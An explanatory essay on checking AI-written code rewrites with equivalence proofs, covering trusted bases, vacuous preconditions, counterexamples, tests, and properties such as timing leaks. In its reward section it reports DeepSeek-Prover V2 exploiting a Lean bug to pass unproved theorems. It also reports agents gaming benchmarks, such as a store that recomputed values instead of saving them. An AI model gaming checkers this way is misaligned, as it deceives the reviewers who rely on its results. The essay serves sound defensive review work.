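*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, divides a certificate's trusted base into formal models of components such as processors, components such as linkers that have no formal model, and the tools that check proofs. People have found errors in all three.

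*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reviews everything that CompCert's proof assumes and collects the known errors. None was in the verified parts, and most were at the very end of compilation, in the code that expands and prints assembly instructions.

One error was in the model of a processor. A version of CompCert for Kalray's KVX processor can use a special load instruction that returns 0 for an invalid address, where an ordinary load would crash. The developers defined this instruction in Coq to match the processor's documentation. But CompCert treats any address just past the end of a variable as invalid, while the processor returns 0 only for addresses outside the program's memory pages. A proof could therefore assume that a load from just past a variable returns 0, when the processor could return whatever was stored there. The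 developers have since changed the definition so that no proof can rely on the value such a load returns.

Two models of the same language may also differ. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, the lead designer of seL4, who prefers checking GCC's output to using CompCert because CompCert's assumptions about C may not match those in seL4's proof.

The parser and the rest of the front end determine which program the proof is about, and CompCert's front end once produced the wrong one. Suppose a C file declares an array `t` with three one-byte elements. A function in the same file declares, in a single line, its own `t` with four elements and a second array `s` that is as large as `t`. In C, the inner `t` applies, so `s` should have four elements, but CompCert used the outer `t` and gave `s` only three. The proof was still valid because it starts after the front end has resolved the name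 `t`.

Preconditions are easy to find when they appear in the theorem, but some are built into the tool, such as early Alive2's assumption about function calls and local variables. A model can also assume steps of a proof instead of proving them, and some of the models in Wang and colleagues' tests often did.

The specification of a library function can guarantee more than the function delivers. CompCert assumes that `malloc`, which C programs call to obtain memory, always succeeds, whereas R2C2 allows for failure. An optimization proved correct under CompCert's assumption could remove the programmer's check for failure, although Monniaux and Boulmé know of none that does.

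Solvers and proof checkers have bugs too. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in an SMT solver that could invalidate proofs about cryptographic programs. Checking ordinary rewrites doesn't use that part of the solver. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq. One such bug let users prove a false statement using a type with more than 255 cases.

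Some proofs enlarge the trusted base. Lean's `native_decide` option checks a statement by compiling and running a program, so the proof also depends on Lean's compiler. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows the danger of trusting compiled code, since an error in a low-level text function let Lean accept the theorem without a real proof. Listing the axioms a proof uses reveals this kind of dependence. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu audited 197 proofs by the model Kimina-Prover and found that 11 used `native_decide`.

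The last part of the trusted base is whatever turns the checked program into the one that runs. For example, CompCert printed some instructions for a × b + c with the arguments in the wrong order, a mistake that can turn 2 × 3 + 4 = 10 into 2 + 3 × 4 = 14. Another bug, in copying blocks of memory, produced wrong code on four types of processor without any warning. Monniaux and Boulmé recommend ordinary remedies, such as systematically testing every case.

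*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes a memory error in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program uses. AI agents had written a version of the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data restores the original. Another agent then ran the program more than 105 million times on generated inputs and found no memory errors in the Lean code, but found the one in the runtime. A 156-byte file could state its data size as 2^64 − 1 bytes. The runtime added 24 bytes for bookkeeping, the sum wrapped around to 23, and the program could then write far more data than the reserved memory could hold.

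Users can shrink this part of the trusted base. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a nuclear plant safety system whose developers avoid every CompCert extension that lacks a proof. AbsInt sells a tool that compares CompCert's output with the final binary for certain processors.

Proofs about the binary itself remove the compiler from the trusted base, but they have their own assumptions. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof about a complete Linux program. The proof assumes one specific processor, an operating system that never refuses certain requests for memory, and no outside interference. It also allows the program to crash before it reaches its main function.

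Finally, the certificate must be about the same files the reviewer is looking at. CertiBlock, the system in *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026), stores a *digest* of the source and another of the target. A digest is a short fingerprint that in practice changes if any byte of the file does. The checker recomputes both digests before it reads anything else, and rejects the certificate if either differs from the stored one.

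### Proofs that cover no inputs

A proof is *vacuous* if no input meets its precondition. Suppose an AI rewrites a function that averages two 8-bit numbers, x and y. One precondition requires x + y to be at most 255, and another, added later, requires x to be above 200 and y above 100. No pair of numbers satisfies both, so even a rewrite that always returns 0 would pass.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a study of models that translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers gave a model a deliberately wrong step, that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45). The model made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false statement became provable.

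The basic test of a precondition is to find one input it allows. Alive2 does this automatically, and in a proof assistant someone can prove that a particular value meets the precondition. But that isn't enough, because a precondition that allows only x = y = 0 would also pass. A more informative test is to record inputs from the running program and count how many the precondition allows.

A proof of refinement is also empty if the source has undefined behavior on every allowed input, because any target then refines it. Running the source on the recorded inputs with a *sanitizer*, a tool that reports many kinds of undefined behavior as they happen, can expose this.

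Another good test is to submit a target that is obviously wrong. If the checker proves it equivalent too, the theorem or the tool is faulty. LARK ran this test with 42 damaged kernels.

### Does the old program settle what to prove?

In 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had translated one of the company's code libraries into formal models and produced 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, accept that the bugs are real but deny that such a run shows the code is correct.

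One objection is that a formal model written by an AI is only the AI's interpretation of the code. If the AI leaves out an error path, proofs about the model will still succeed. In one test, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a distributed database, uses an algorithm called Raft. Claude returned essentially the description in the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the code.

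Their other objection is that the theorem may not express what people want, especially when an agent earns a reward for any completed proof. Keles (2026) makes a similar argument in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*: someone has to examine the definitions, the models and the proof checker, even if nobody has to read the proofs. Keles therefore wants people to name the properties they proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

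The second objection has a good reply in the case of equivalence, because the old program is the specification. Nobody has to write down what a tax calculation should return if the new version must return what the old one does. This works when the owner wants to keep the old behavior, including its bugs, but not when the rewrite is also supposed to fix something. Someone still has to choose the preconditions and the observable behavior. In a port, they also have to decide which data in one language corresponds to which data in the other.

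The reply does little to answer the first objection. If an AI writes formal models of both programs, it can omit the same error path from both. The models will then be equivalent even if the new program handles that error differently. Tools such as R2C2 and LARK avoid this by using an ordinary program, rather than an AI, to do the translation. Even then, the theorem applies only to the code that was translated, and LARK's developers had sometimes altered that code first.

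Where no such translator exists, Tolmach and Klaus suggest compiling the formal model and running it alongside the real program on the same generated inputs. This can't prove that the two agree, but it finds some mistakes with little effort.

### When passing the checker earns a reward

Monniaux and Boulmé think CompCert's developers are very unlikely to stumble on a bug in Coq that lets them prove a wrong optimization correct without anyone noticing. That is reasonable for people who aren't looking for such bugs, but a model in training gets the same reward for exploiting one as for a real proof.

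One model trained by reinforcement learning is known to have done this. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, summarizes what Lean users found in its published proofs. At least three used the command `apply?`, which makes Lean search for the next step and leaves a placeholder in the proof. Combined with a trick involving types, the command made Lean 4.9.0 hide the placeholder and never send the theorem to the proof checker. Asking Lean for the theorem's axioms would have exposed the problem, because Lean would have reported that the theorem didn't exist. Rechecking the saved proofs with a separate tool would not have been enough on its own, because the theorem was never saved.

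Two recent cases also provide direct evidence that current models can help find errors in proof checkers. In July 2026, according to Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a bug that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted. That month, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, adds that a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it too. The "disproof" exploited a different bug in each checker. Kumar couldn't rule out that the model had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

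We can only infer that models trained against equivalence checkers will behave the same way, because the documented case comes from mathematics. A commenter in the DeepSeek discussion predicted that every model trained by reinforcement learning will use an exploit once it finds one, and the argument is convincing. But Fang and colleagues, who trained a model on Alive2's verdicts, found only a couple of wrong verdicts in their tests and no sign that the model had learned to trigger them.

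The risk is serious enough to justify a second checker that played no part in the training. It has to be up to date. Lean (2026) recommends this for anyone who has to deal with deliberately deceptive proofs, because the Collatz bug also got past comparator, the tool it recommends for checking them. (The risk is greater still if the AI can rewrite the checker.)

### Refuted: replaying the counterexample

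The first step with a counterexample is to run both programs on it, built with production settings. The rewrite is wrong if the outputs differ, the input is allowed, and the original program has no undefined behavior on that input. In that case, the input belongs in the test suite.

Even if the outputs agree, the rewrite may be wrong. For example, one LLVM bug reordered a sum as (a + c) + (b + d) but kept the flag that marks the additions as free of overflow. For the 8-bit inputs 100, −100, 100 and −100, the source returns 0. On a real processor, the target's two inner sums wrap around to −56 and 56. The total is still 0, so a replay shows no difference. But the flag is now false, and a later optimization that relies on it could produce wrong code. When a checker compares IR, the reviewer therefore has to read its explanation as well as replay the input.

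False alarms have several common causes:

- The input is one that no caller supplies, such as an array with the wrong length. The precondition should say so.
- The values describe a point in the middle of a loop that no allowed input can reach. The proof needs a stronger invariant.
- The tool replaced an instruction it doesn't support with an unknown function.
- The source has undefined behavior that the compiler happened to resolve in one particular way, as in most of R2C2's false alarms.

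For the last kind, running the source in an interpreter that stops at undefined behavior helps. CompCert includes one, but Monniaux and Boulmé describe how it rejected correct programs that set a few bits of a local variable before initializing the rest. If the undefined behavior is real, the owner has to decide whether the new program must match what the old binary does in that case.

Sometimes a counterexample shows a real difference that doesn't matter, because no user will ever supply that input. It is then better to add a precondition that excludes it and run the check again than to ignore the counterexample, because the tool reports only one at a time and the next one may matter.

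### No answer: smaller steps and narrower claims

A timeout often concerns only part of a rewrite. Checking one function at a time shows which functions the tool can decide, and the old code can stay in place for the rest. Simplifying the check also helps. In *LLM-Vectorizer* (2024), simplifications designed for vectorized loops let Alive2 verify 31 examples on which it had timed out.

The program that makes the rewrite can supply some of the missing information. In Axon, described in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026), each optimization produces a record that the checker verifies. For every instruction in the target, the record gives a matching instruction in the source and the expressions that should be equal at that point. It also lists the source steps that correspond to each target step, so the checker doesn't have to search for them.

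A stronger precondition can make a proof easier, at the price of covering fewer inputs. The program can make up for this by testing the precondition when it runs. For 8-bit numbers that wrap, replacing x × 2 / 2 with x is correct only when x is below 128, so the new function can be

```
if (x < 128) return x;
else return old_version(x);
```

This is equivalent to the source on all 256 inputs. In an example this small, the test may take more time than it saves, but it can be worthwhile when the function is slow. The same method works for a bounded result. If a check covers arrays of up to 64 elements, the program can send longer arrays to the old code. This is useful only if most real arrays are short, and it requires someone to maintain both versions.

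### No answer: checking each result as the program runs

A program can also check its results each time it runs. CoV (Chain of Verification), a 2026 system, uses this approach on loops that a language model has vectorized. It first rejects code that has syntax errors or gives different results from the original in trial runs. It then tries Alive2. If Alive2 is inconclusive, CoV adds checks to the program itself and runs them in batches and in parallel to save time.

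On 151 loops from a standard benchmark, CoV increased vectorization coverage by 13.9% over LLVM and 10.6% over GCC, with both compilers set to a high optimization level. It also vectorized loops in three realistic applications that the compilers had not vectorized. These figures measure how much code CoV could vectorize and don't show how much time it saved after subtracting the time spent on checks.

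Checks like these are most attractive when confirming an answer is much easier than finding it. Sorting a million numbers takes about 20 million comparisons, but confirming that the result is in order takes just under a million. The program must also confirm that the same numbers are still there, for example by counting how often each one occurs. If a check fails, the program can run the old sorting function on a saved copy of the list. This could make it safe to replace one sorting algorithm with another, a change that translation validation handles badly. The check has to finish before anything uses the result, and the program needs a time limit in case the new code never stops.

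### No answer: relying on tests

Many systems that optimize code with AI rely on tests alone. *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (Mikek, Vashchilenko and colleagues, 2026) presents ACCLAIM, in which models rewrite a C program at the level of source code, IR and assembly. A testing agent writes a script that generates 10 inputs to look for errors and five large ones to measure speed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, 51.4% of the rewrites passed. The final programs were on average 1.25 times as fast as Clang's heavily optimized output, though the median speedup was 1.10.

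A rewrite that is wrong on one input in a thousand has a 98.5% chance of passing fifteen random tests. ACCLAIM keeps the fastest version that passes, which favors errors that make the code faster and that the tests miss. Mikek and colleagues saw no attempts to cheat, and they hid the full test cases from the agents that wrote the code. They acknowledge that tests can miss errors and leave translation validation to future work.

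The LLM-Vectorizer results illustrate how much tests can miss. Of 149 programs, 125 had a rewrite that passed its tests. Alive2 raised the number of rewrites known to be wrong from 24 to 61, so at least 37 of the 125 that had passed, or 30%, were incorrect. Current models make fewer mistakes, but tests can still miss them.

Combining tests with proofs of selected properties is better. In *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting*, Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh (2026) used a model to move two functions of Geant4, a particle simulation toolkit, from CPUs to GPUs. Lean proofs show that the GPU code handles each input exactly once, and a bounded check covers array positions. Tests compare the results with those of the old code and check that they obey conservation laws. Further tests, withheld from the search, use new random numbers and inputs close to points where a small change would alter a decision.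 The new functions ran 14 and 24 times as fast as the old ones.

In that system, a "certificate" is a record of a failed attempt. It lists the conflicting choices, the requirement they broke and the evidence, so that the search can block the same mistake later. In one experiment, these records raised the share of candidates that passed the required checks from 55% to 90%. Jha and colleagues say that passing these checks does not establish equivalence on all inputs. Anyone who receives a "certificate" from such a tool should first find out what the word means in that tool.

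The remaining option is to keep the old code, as Fang and colleagues' system does whenever Alive2 can't prove a rewrite correct. This is usually the right decision when the rewrite offers only a small speedup and the code handles money or untrusted files.

### A checklist for the reviewer

1. Compute the digests of the source and target yourself and compare them with those in the certificate. Find out which tools turned the checked code into the binary you will run.
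2. Read the theorem. Write down the observable behavior, the preconditions, and any limits on loops, array sizes or number widths. Find out who chose them, and don't leave that choice to the AI that wrote the target.
3. Run inputs recorded from the old program through the precondition and count how many it allows. Check the source for undefined behavior on the same inputs.
4. Give the checker a target that you know is wrong.
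5. List the proof's axioms and unproved steps. Look up known bugs in the versions of the tools used, and run a second, up-to-date checker if a model wrote the proof.
6. Replay every counterexample, and record the reason for each one you dismiss.
7. For each part without a proof, record whether it relies on a run-time check, tests or the old code.
8. Run the ordinary test suite on the final binary.

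## Properties that an equivalence proof does not cover

A rewrite can pass every step of the checklist and still use too much memory, leak a password or keep a dangerous bug. Some of these gaps come from a narrow definition of behavior, and a broader one would close them. Others remain under any definition, either because of how refinement works or because the proof takes the original code as its standard.

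*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a complete proof with a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. If the only requirement is the correct sum, modulo 256, for every pair of inputs, people can state it exactly and a proof covers it completely. That proof doesn't cover the circuit's speed, power use or heat tolerance, each of which needs its own requirement and a more detailed model of the hardware.

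### Time, memory and energy

Equivalence proofs usually leave out time, memory and energy, so they can't show that a rewrite is faster. When AI agents optimized the Lean version of zlib, Lean rechecked the proof after each change, and separate benchmarks measured the speed. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the Lean version compressed a 212 MB test collection in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust program, but used more memory.

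Speed measured on a benchmark may not carry over to other data. *The engine knew the row numbers* (2026) discusses GenDB-V, a system in which AI agents write database engines and then formally verify them. Some of the code relied on how TPC-H, a standard benchmark, numbers its rows. That code gives correct answers on every database but is fast only on data from the benchmark's generator. The article recommends freezing the program and then measuring it on new workloads.

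Memory use can make a correct program useless. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. The first working version of one store used its entire 8 GB memory budget while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of testing. None of the finished stores reclaimed space from old data, because their logs never filled up during a 30-second benchmark. Several would eventually reach a fixed limit and stop.

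Some tools can prove limits on these resources. In 2014, researchers extended CompCert so that a stack limit proved for a C program also holds for the compiled code. Other tools calculate an upper bound on a program's running time, but they need a detailed model of the processor, and the bound can be far above the usual time. For energy, the only practical option is usually to measure the program on the real machine.

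### A database that recomputed its data

Liu and colleagues also describe a key-value store that suddenly became about six times faster after some 12 rounds without progress. The speedup surprised a reviewer, who read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads values. The benchmark computed each test value from its key and a small seed, so the agent stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on each read. The recomputed values matched, and the code passed every correctness check.

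This made the store faster because all the data now fit in memory. In the team's main experiments, 250 million values of 100 bytes would take up 25 GB, and the seeds only 4 GB.

Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells the case as a database that stopped storing data. The store could not return a value that a user had saved unless the value came from the benchmark's generator. This would happen even without a crash, so the failure went beyond durability (whether data survives a crash), which is the problem Lorica's description suggests.

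A check using the ordinary definition of behavior would have caught this. Suppose the source is a simple store that keeps every value, the answer to each read is observable, and any 100-byte value is allowed. The two stores can't be equivalent, because the rewrite's 16 bytes can distinguish at most 2^128 values for any given key, and there are 2^800 values of 100 bytes. A solver would only need to find one value that a read doesn't return.

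However, the fast store is equivalent to the source under a precondition that every value comes from the benchmark's generator. Krentsel and colleagues blame the failure on an unrealistic model of the data and a missing requirement that the store keep whatever clients supply. The remedy takes little work here. The reviewer has to check that the precondition allows the values real users store, and the tests should use values that the program can't predict.

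Another store in the study dropped new data if it searched 64 positions without finding a free one. According to a comment in its code, this "should be extremely rare." The tests never triggered it, but an attempt to prove equivalence for all sequences of reads and writes would have failed.

### Data that must survive a crash

A rewrite can also make data less durable while returning the right answer in every uninterrupted run. PostgreSQL's documentation lists settings that make the database faster for users who don't need full durability. One option is to turn off `fsync`, the setting that forces changes to be written to disk. With it off, the data still survives if only the database program crashes, but an operating system crash can lose or corrupt it.

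Suppose an AI made this change to speed up a database. A definition of behavior that covers only requests and answers would let it pass. To catch the change, the definition has to treat a crash as an event that can happen at any moment. The source then guarantees traces like this one:

save 5 under k, receive confirmation, crash, restart, read k, receive 5.

The last step of the rewritten code might return an older value. The original never produces that trace, so refinement fails. The gap in the proof's coverage therefore comes from the chosen model, and a broader model closes it.

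Someone also has to decide how much data a store may lose in a crash. The stores in Liu and colleagues' study were allowed to lose the most recent changes, provided that if a change survived, all earlier changes from the same thread survived too.

Covering crashes makes the proof harder, because it has to consider a crash between any two steps and needs a model of the disk. Krentsel and colleagues warn that such a proof may assume guarantees about writing to disk that the actual device doesn't provide. Cutting the power during tests is therefore still worthwhile.

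### Secrets left in memory

Careful programmers overwrite a password in memory with zeros once they no longer need it. An optimizer may remove this step because the program never reads the zeros. The password then stays in memory, where an attacker who exploits a bug elsewhere in the program may find it. *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) uses this as its leading example of an optimization that is correct but insecure. GCC removes such writes by default whenever optimization is on, and researchers have formally proved this optimization correct.

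The proof misses this because, in its model of the computer, a function's local variables cease to exist when the function returns. On a real machine, their contents stay in memory until something overwrites them. D'Silva and colleagues found the same problem with inlining, which copies a function's body into the function that calls it. A password that used to be in memory only briefly may then stay there until the larger function finishes.

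C programmers can declare the variable `volatile`, which requires the compiler to keep every access to it. CompCert treats such accesses as observable, so its proof covers the overwriting too. But D'Silva and colleagues point out that programmers often misuse `volatile` and that compilers have handled it incorrectly. Some libraries offer a special function for erasing memory, such as Microsoft's `SecureZeroMemory`. Turning off all optimization is safer but can make a program about five times slower.

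It isn't always clear who should prevent these leaks. Xu, Lu and colleagues explain in *Silent Bugs Matter* that compiler developers expect users to know the language's rules, while users may wrongly assume their code is secure. Someone requesting an AI rewrite can avoid this dispute by listing every secret the target must erase.

### Why refinement does not preserve secrecy

Many important guarantees concern one run at a time, such as "the program never pays out more than the balance." Such a guarantee amounts to a set G of acceptable traces, and a program meets it if all its traces are in G. Refinement preserves every guarantee of this kind, because

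Beh(target) ⊆ Beh(source) ⊆ G.

Secrecy is different because it depends on comparing runs. A program keeps a secret if an observer sees the same thing whatever the secret is, and a single trace can't show that. Suppose the secret is one bit, and the source may print either 0 or 1 regardless of the secret. A target that prints the secret produces only outputs the source allows, but it reveals the secret.

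| Secret | Source may print | Target prints |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

In each row, the target prints something the source was allowed to print, so the target refines the source. But the target's output reveals the secret, even though the source's possible outputs are the same in both rows.

This can happen in practice when a program returns memory it never initialized. LLVM's `undef` allows any value there, including part of an old password left in that memory.

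Recording more detail in each trace doesn't solve this problem, because refinement still allows the target's choice among the source's traces to depend on the secret. Requiring the target to keep all the source's choices would rule out this example, but it would also forbid many ordinary optimizations. A better remedy is a separate proof that compares two runs of the target.

If the source has exactly one defined result for each input, the target must return the same result, so it can't leak anything new through that result. The target can still leak information through effects that the trace omits, such as running time.

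### The same answers, but 40 guesses instead of 10,000

Suppose a program checks a four-digit PIN by comparing every digit before it answers. An AI rewrites it to stop at the first wrong digit:

```
source:  diff = 0;
         for (i = 0; i < 4; i++)  diff = diff | (guess[i] ^ pin[i]);
         return diff == 0;
target:  for (i = 0; i < 4; i++)  if (guess[i] != pin[i]) return false;
         return true;
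```

In the source, `^` gives 0 only if the two digits are equal, and `|` keeps any difference found so far. Both programs return true exactly when all four digits match, so they give the same result for all 100 million combinations of PIN and guess, and a solver would prove them equivalent. The target also does less work, because it reads an average of 1.1 digits on a random guess while the source always reads four.

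The number of digits the target reads depends on how many are correct. If the PIN is 7294, an attacker who can measure the time sees this:

| Guess | Answer | Digits read by source | Digits read by target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | false | 4 | 1 |
| 7000 | false | 4 | 2 |
| 7200 | false | 4 | 3 |
| 7290 | false | 4 | 4 |
| 7294 | true | 4 | 4 |

The attacker tries 0000, 1000, 2000 and so on until the answer takes slightly longer, which happens at 7000, so the first digit must be 7. The attacker then varies each of the remaining digits in turn. For this PIN, the attack takes 23 guesses. No digit needs more than ten, so it never takes more than 40. The attacker may have to try all 10,000 PINs against the source. With eight digits, the attack takes at most 80 guesses, compared with up to 100 million against the source.

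Real timings are noisy, so an attacker may need to repeat each guess many times. Locking the account after a few wrong guesses would help defend both versions. But the rewrite still removed a protection, even though the proof of equivalence is correct.

A *side channel* leaks information through running time, power use or similar effects. Cryptographic programmers defend against timing attacks by writing *constant-time* code, in which secrets never affect which branch the program takes or which memory addresses it uses. Despite the name, the total time may still depend on public data, such as message length. The source above is constant-time, but the target isn't.

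### Compilers that undo constant-time code

An AI may remove such a protection because the code looks wasteful, and ordinary compilers do the same. In one of D'Silva and colleagues' examples, a programmer made both branches of a decision do three multiplications and three additions so that the running time wouldn't reveal which branch ran. One branch repeated the same calculation three times, so the compiler did it once and multiplied the result by 3, which made that branch faster.

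In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) measured how often compiled cryptographic code fails to be constant-time. They compiled eight popular cryptographic libraries with many versions of GCC and LLVM, at seven optimization levels, for six types of processor. This produced 6,608 binaries and 44,604 combinations of a binary and a cryptographic function. They ran each combination eight times in an emulator, varying the secret key and keeping all other randomness fixed. If different keys led to different branches or memory addresses, the code wasn't constant-time.

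The study found leaks introduced by compilers on every type of processor tested, with both compilers and at every optimization level. The most common processors, x86-64 and 64-bit ARM, were less affected. Even a library whose source code had been formally proven free of such leaks had some after compilation.

The usual cause was a compiler that recognized what a piece of arithmetic was for. To choose between x and y without a branch, programmers write

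(x AND m) OR (y AND NOT m),

where m is all ones if the secret bit is 1 and all zeros otherwise. A compiler can work out that this means "if the bit is 1, then x, else y" and produce an ordinary branch. The result is always the same, so the change is correct by every definition of equivalence discussed so far.

Some of the leaks that Schneider and colleagues found may not be exploitable. They may also have missed leaks, since they used only eight runs and held some of the inputs constant. The developers of the affected libraries acknowledged the findings, and two had already provided fixes.

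### Proving that a rewrite stays constant-time

Broadening the definition of behavior helps here, as long as it requires only that the target's branches and addresses don't depend on the secret. Adding the branches and addresses to the trace would be too strict, because the target would have to take the same branches as the source, and almost no optimization could pass.

In 2020, Gilles Barthe, Sandrine Blazy and colleagues proved that a slightly modified version of CompCert preserves this property. Write L(P, p, s) for the list of branches and addresses when program P runs with public input p and secret s. P is constant-time if

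L(P, p, s) = L(P, p, s′)

for every p and every pair of secrets s and s′. One way to prove that a compiler stage preserves this is to show that the target's list can always be calculated from the source's list alone. If two runs of the source have equal lists, the corresponding runs of the target then do too. The PIN rewrite would fail this test. The source's list is the same for every PIN, but the target's list varies, so no calculation could produce it from the source's.

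The team had to remove a few sources of leakage from CompCert but could reuse much of its existing proof. The main drawback for users is that they must use CompCert, which optimizes less than GCC, and start from code that is already constant-time. The usual definition of constant-time also omits some effects, such as instructions that take longer for certain numbers. According to Schneider and colleagues, compilers that protect against side channels are rarely used in practice because they support few processors and may require expert annotations. Linux distributions compile their security libraries with GCC and LLVM.

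An AI-written target needs its own check for leaked secrets, since no theorem guarantees that the model's output is free of leaks. A product program can run two copies of the target with the same public input but different secrets. The checker must prove that both copies take the same branches and use the same memory addresses. This is often easier than comparing two different programs, because the copies have the same structure. The check should cover the machine code, since compiling the target may remove the protection.

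Checking for new leaks can be much harder than checking correctness. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) studied the optimization that removes unused writes, such as one that overwrites a password with zeros. Checking that a removal is correct takes polynomial time, but no algorithm can always decide whether it has introduced a leak. Even for programs with finitely many states, the problem is PSPACE-hard, so no efficient method is known.

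This limit applies to checking a removal after it has been made. Deng and Namjoshi avoid it with an efficient algorithm that removes a write only when it can show the removal is safe, so it keeps some writes that could safely be removed. They also show that for several other optimizations, correctness implies security.

### Bugs, vulnerabilities and hidden functions in the source

Because the source defines what counts as correct, an equivalent target has to keep its bugs, and richer traces don't change that.

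Suppose the PIN check also accepts 0000 for every account because a developer forgot to remove a master code added for testing. An equivalent target has to accept 0000 too. If an AI worked from a description of what the check should do and wrote a version without the master code, the equivalence checker would reject it and report a counterexample, such as the guess 0000 for the PIN 7294. A reviewer who gets a counterexample should also consider that the source may be wrong.

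Because of the same strictness, an AI can't add its own master code to the target without breaking the proof, as long as the check's answer is observable and the precondition allows the master code as a guess. Ordinary tests would almost certainly miss a master code of 20 random characters.

Refinement doesn't constrain the target where the source's behavior is undefined, so vulnerabilities caused by undefined behavior may or may not survive the rewrite. The target may even drop a safety check. In an example from D'Silva and colleagues, a function multiplies the number of elements by 4, the size of each in bytes, and stops if the result is smaller than the number of elements, which would indicate an overflow. With 32-bit numbers, 1,073,741,825 × 4 wraps around to 4, so the check should catch it. But signed overflow is undefined in C, so the compiler may assume it never happens and delete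 the check. The program then reserves 4 bytes for more than a billion elements.

Compiling with an option that makes signed overflow wrap around keeps this check but prevents some optimizations. The general remedy for faults is to prove the important safety properties separately. If a property concerns single runs, a proof about the source also covers any target that refines the source, provided the trace includes the relevant events. However, someone has to choose the properties, and the proofs can be far longer than the program.

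### Proving that a bug fix changes nothing else

A bug fix is meant to change the program's behavior, so an equivalence checker should reject it. The useful question is whether it changes anything else. The faulty 8-bit average, for example, is wrong only on the 32,640 pairs whose sum reaches 256. Let D be the set of inputs on which the fix should have an effect, which here means those pairs. The reviewer then needs two proofs:

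- For every input outside D, the old and new programs return the same result. In the example, this covers the other 32,896 pairs.
- For every input in D, the new program meets a new requirement, such as matching an average calculated with 16-bit numbers.

The result depends on who chooses D. If an AI puts every input in D, the first proof covers no inputs. A solver can help check D by searching it for inputs on which the two programs still agree, since these may not belong there. The example has no such inputs.

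*Regression verification*, which Benny Godlin and Ofer Strichman introduced in 2009, extends this kind of comparison to whole programs that have changed only slightly. It pairs the functions of the two versions and starts with those that call no others. Once it has proved a pair equivalent, it replaces calls to them with a placeholder constrained only to return equal results for equal inputs, so the solver never has to analyze those functions again. For a function that calls itself, the method assumes that the inner calls in the two versions are equivalent and proves that the rest is too. It treats loops the same way.

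This method works well if most functions are unchanged, but it proves only that the two versions produce the same results whenever both finish. The new version could still run forever, so termination needs a separate proof. The method can also fail on harmless changes. For example, a fix might change how a function treats negative numbers when the rest of the program only passes it lengths. The program then behaves as before, but the two versions of the function differ. The proof needs a precondition that the input is never negative, and a person or a model has to supply it.

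For a new feature, listing every intended difference may be impractical. *Differential assertion checking*, which Shuvendu Lahiri and colleagues presented in 2013, is a narrower check. An *assertion* is a condition that should hold whenever the program reaches a given point, such as "the divisor is not zero." The checker searches for an input on which the old version satisfies all its assertions and the new version violates one.

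Suppose a function averages a list of numbers and asserts that the count isn't zero before it divides. The new version is supposed to skip negative numbers. The checker reports the list containing only −5, because the old version divides by 1, while the new version's count is zero and its assertion fails. It doesn't report the empty list, on which both versions fail. An ordinary check of the new version would report both lists, and in a large program the old failures could make the new one hard to find.

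The method needs no list of intended differences, but it guarantees much less than equivalence. For example, a version that returned 0 for every list would pass because it never divides. The method still needs invariants that relate the loops in the two versions.

These difficulties are a good reason not to combine a port with bug fixes. A team can first port the program with its bugs, prove refinement for the whole port, and then fix each bug in a separate small change. The set D then describes only one fix at a time, so it is short enough for a person to read.

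## AI systems that rewrite their own software

When an AI system rewrites its own software, it also helps to separate changes that preserve behavior from changes that alter it. An equivalence rule can require a faster GPU kernel to produce the same results as the old one. The same rule would block most improvements to an agent's instructions, because new instructions are useful only if they change how the agent acts.

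| What the system changes | Intended effect | What an equivalence requirement could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Compilers, GPU kernels, code that serves a model to users | Same behavior, less time or memory | Refinement, plus a limit on rounding errors |
| Training methods, an agent's instructions and tools | Different behavior | No change outside the intended area |
| Model weights | Different behavior after retraining, similar behavior after compression | Similar outputs, for small networks and limited inputs |

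Compilers, kernels and serving code are ordinary programs, so a company can demand the usual certificates for them. These certificates don't limit how capable the system becomes, because a kernel that returns the same results in half the time lets the company train a larger model, or lets the same model work on a problem for longer. For example, AlphaEvolve's faster kernel shortened Gemini's training.

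An agent's code usually combines ordinary code with calls to a language model. A proof can treat the model as an unknown function that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. That is enough to certify a rewrite of the code around the model, but if the rewrite changes even one word of the prompt, the proof no longer covers the model's answer. A narrower proof can still be useful when an agent rewrites, for example, its search tool. A company could require a proof that the agent still asks a person for permission in every case where it used to ask.

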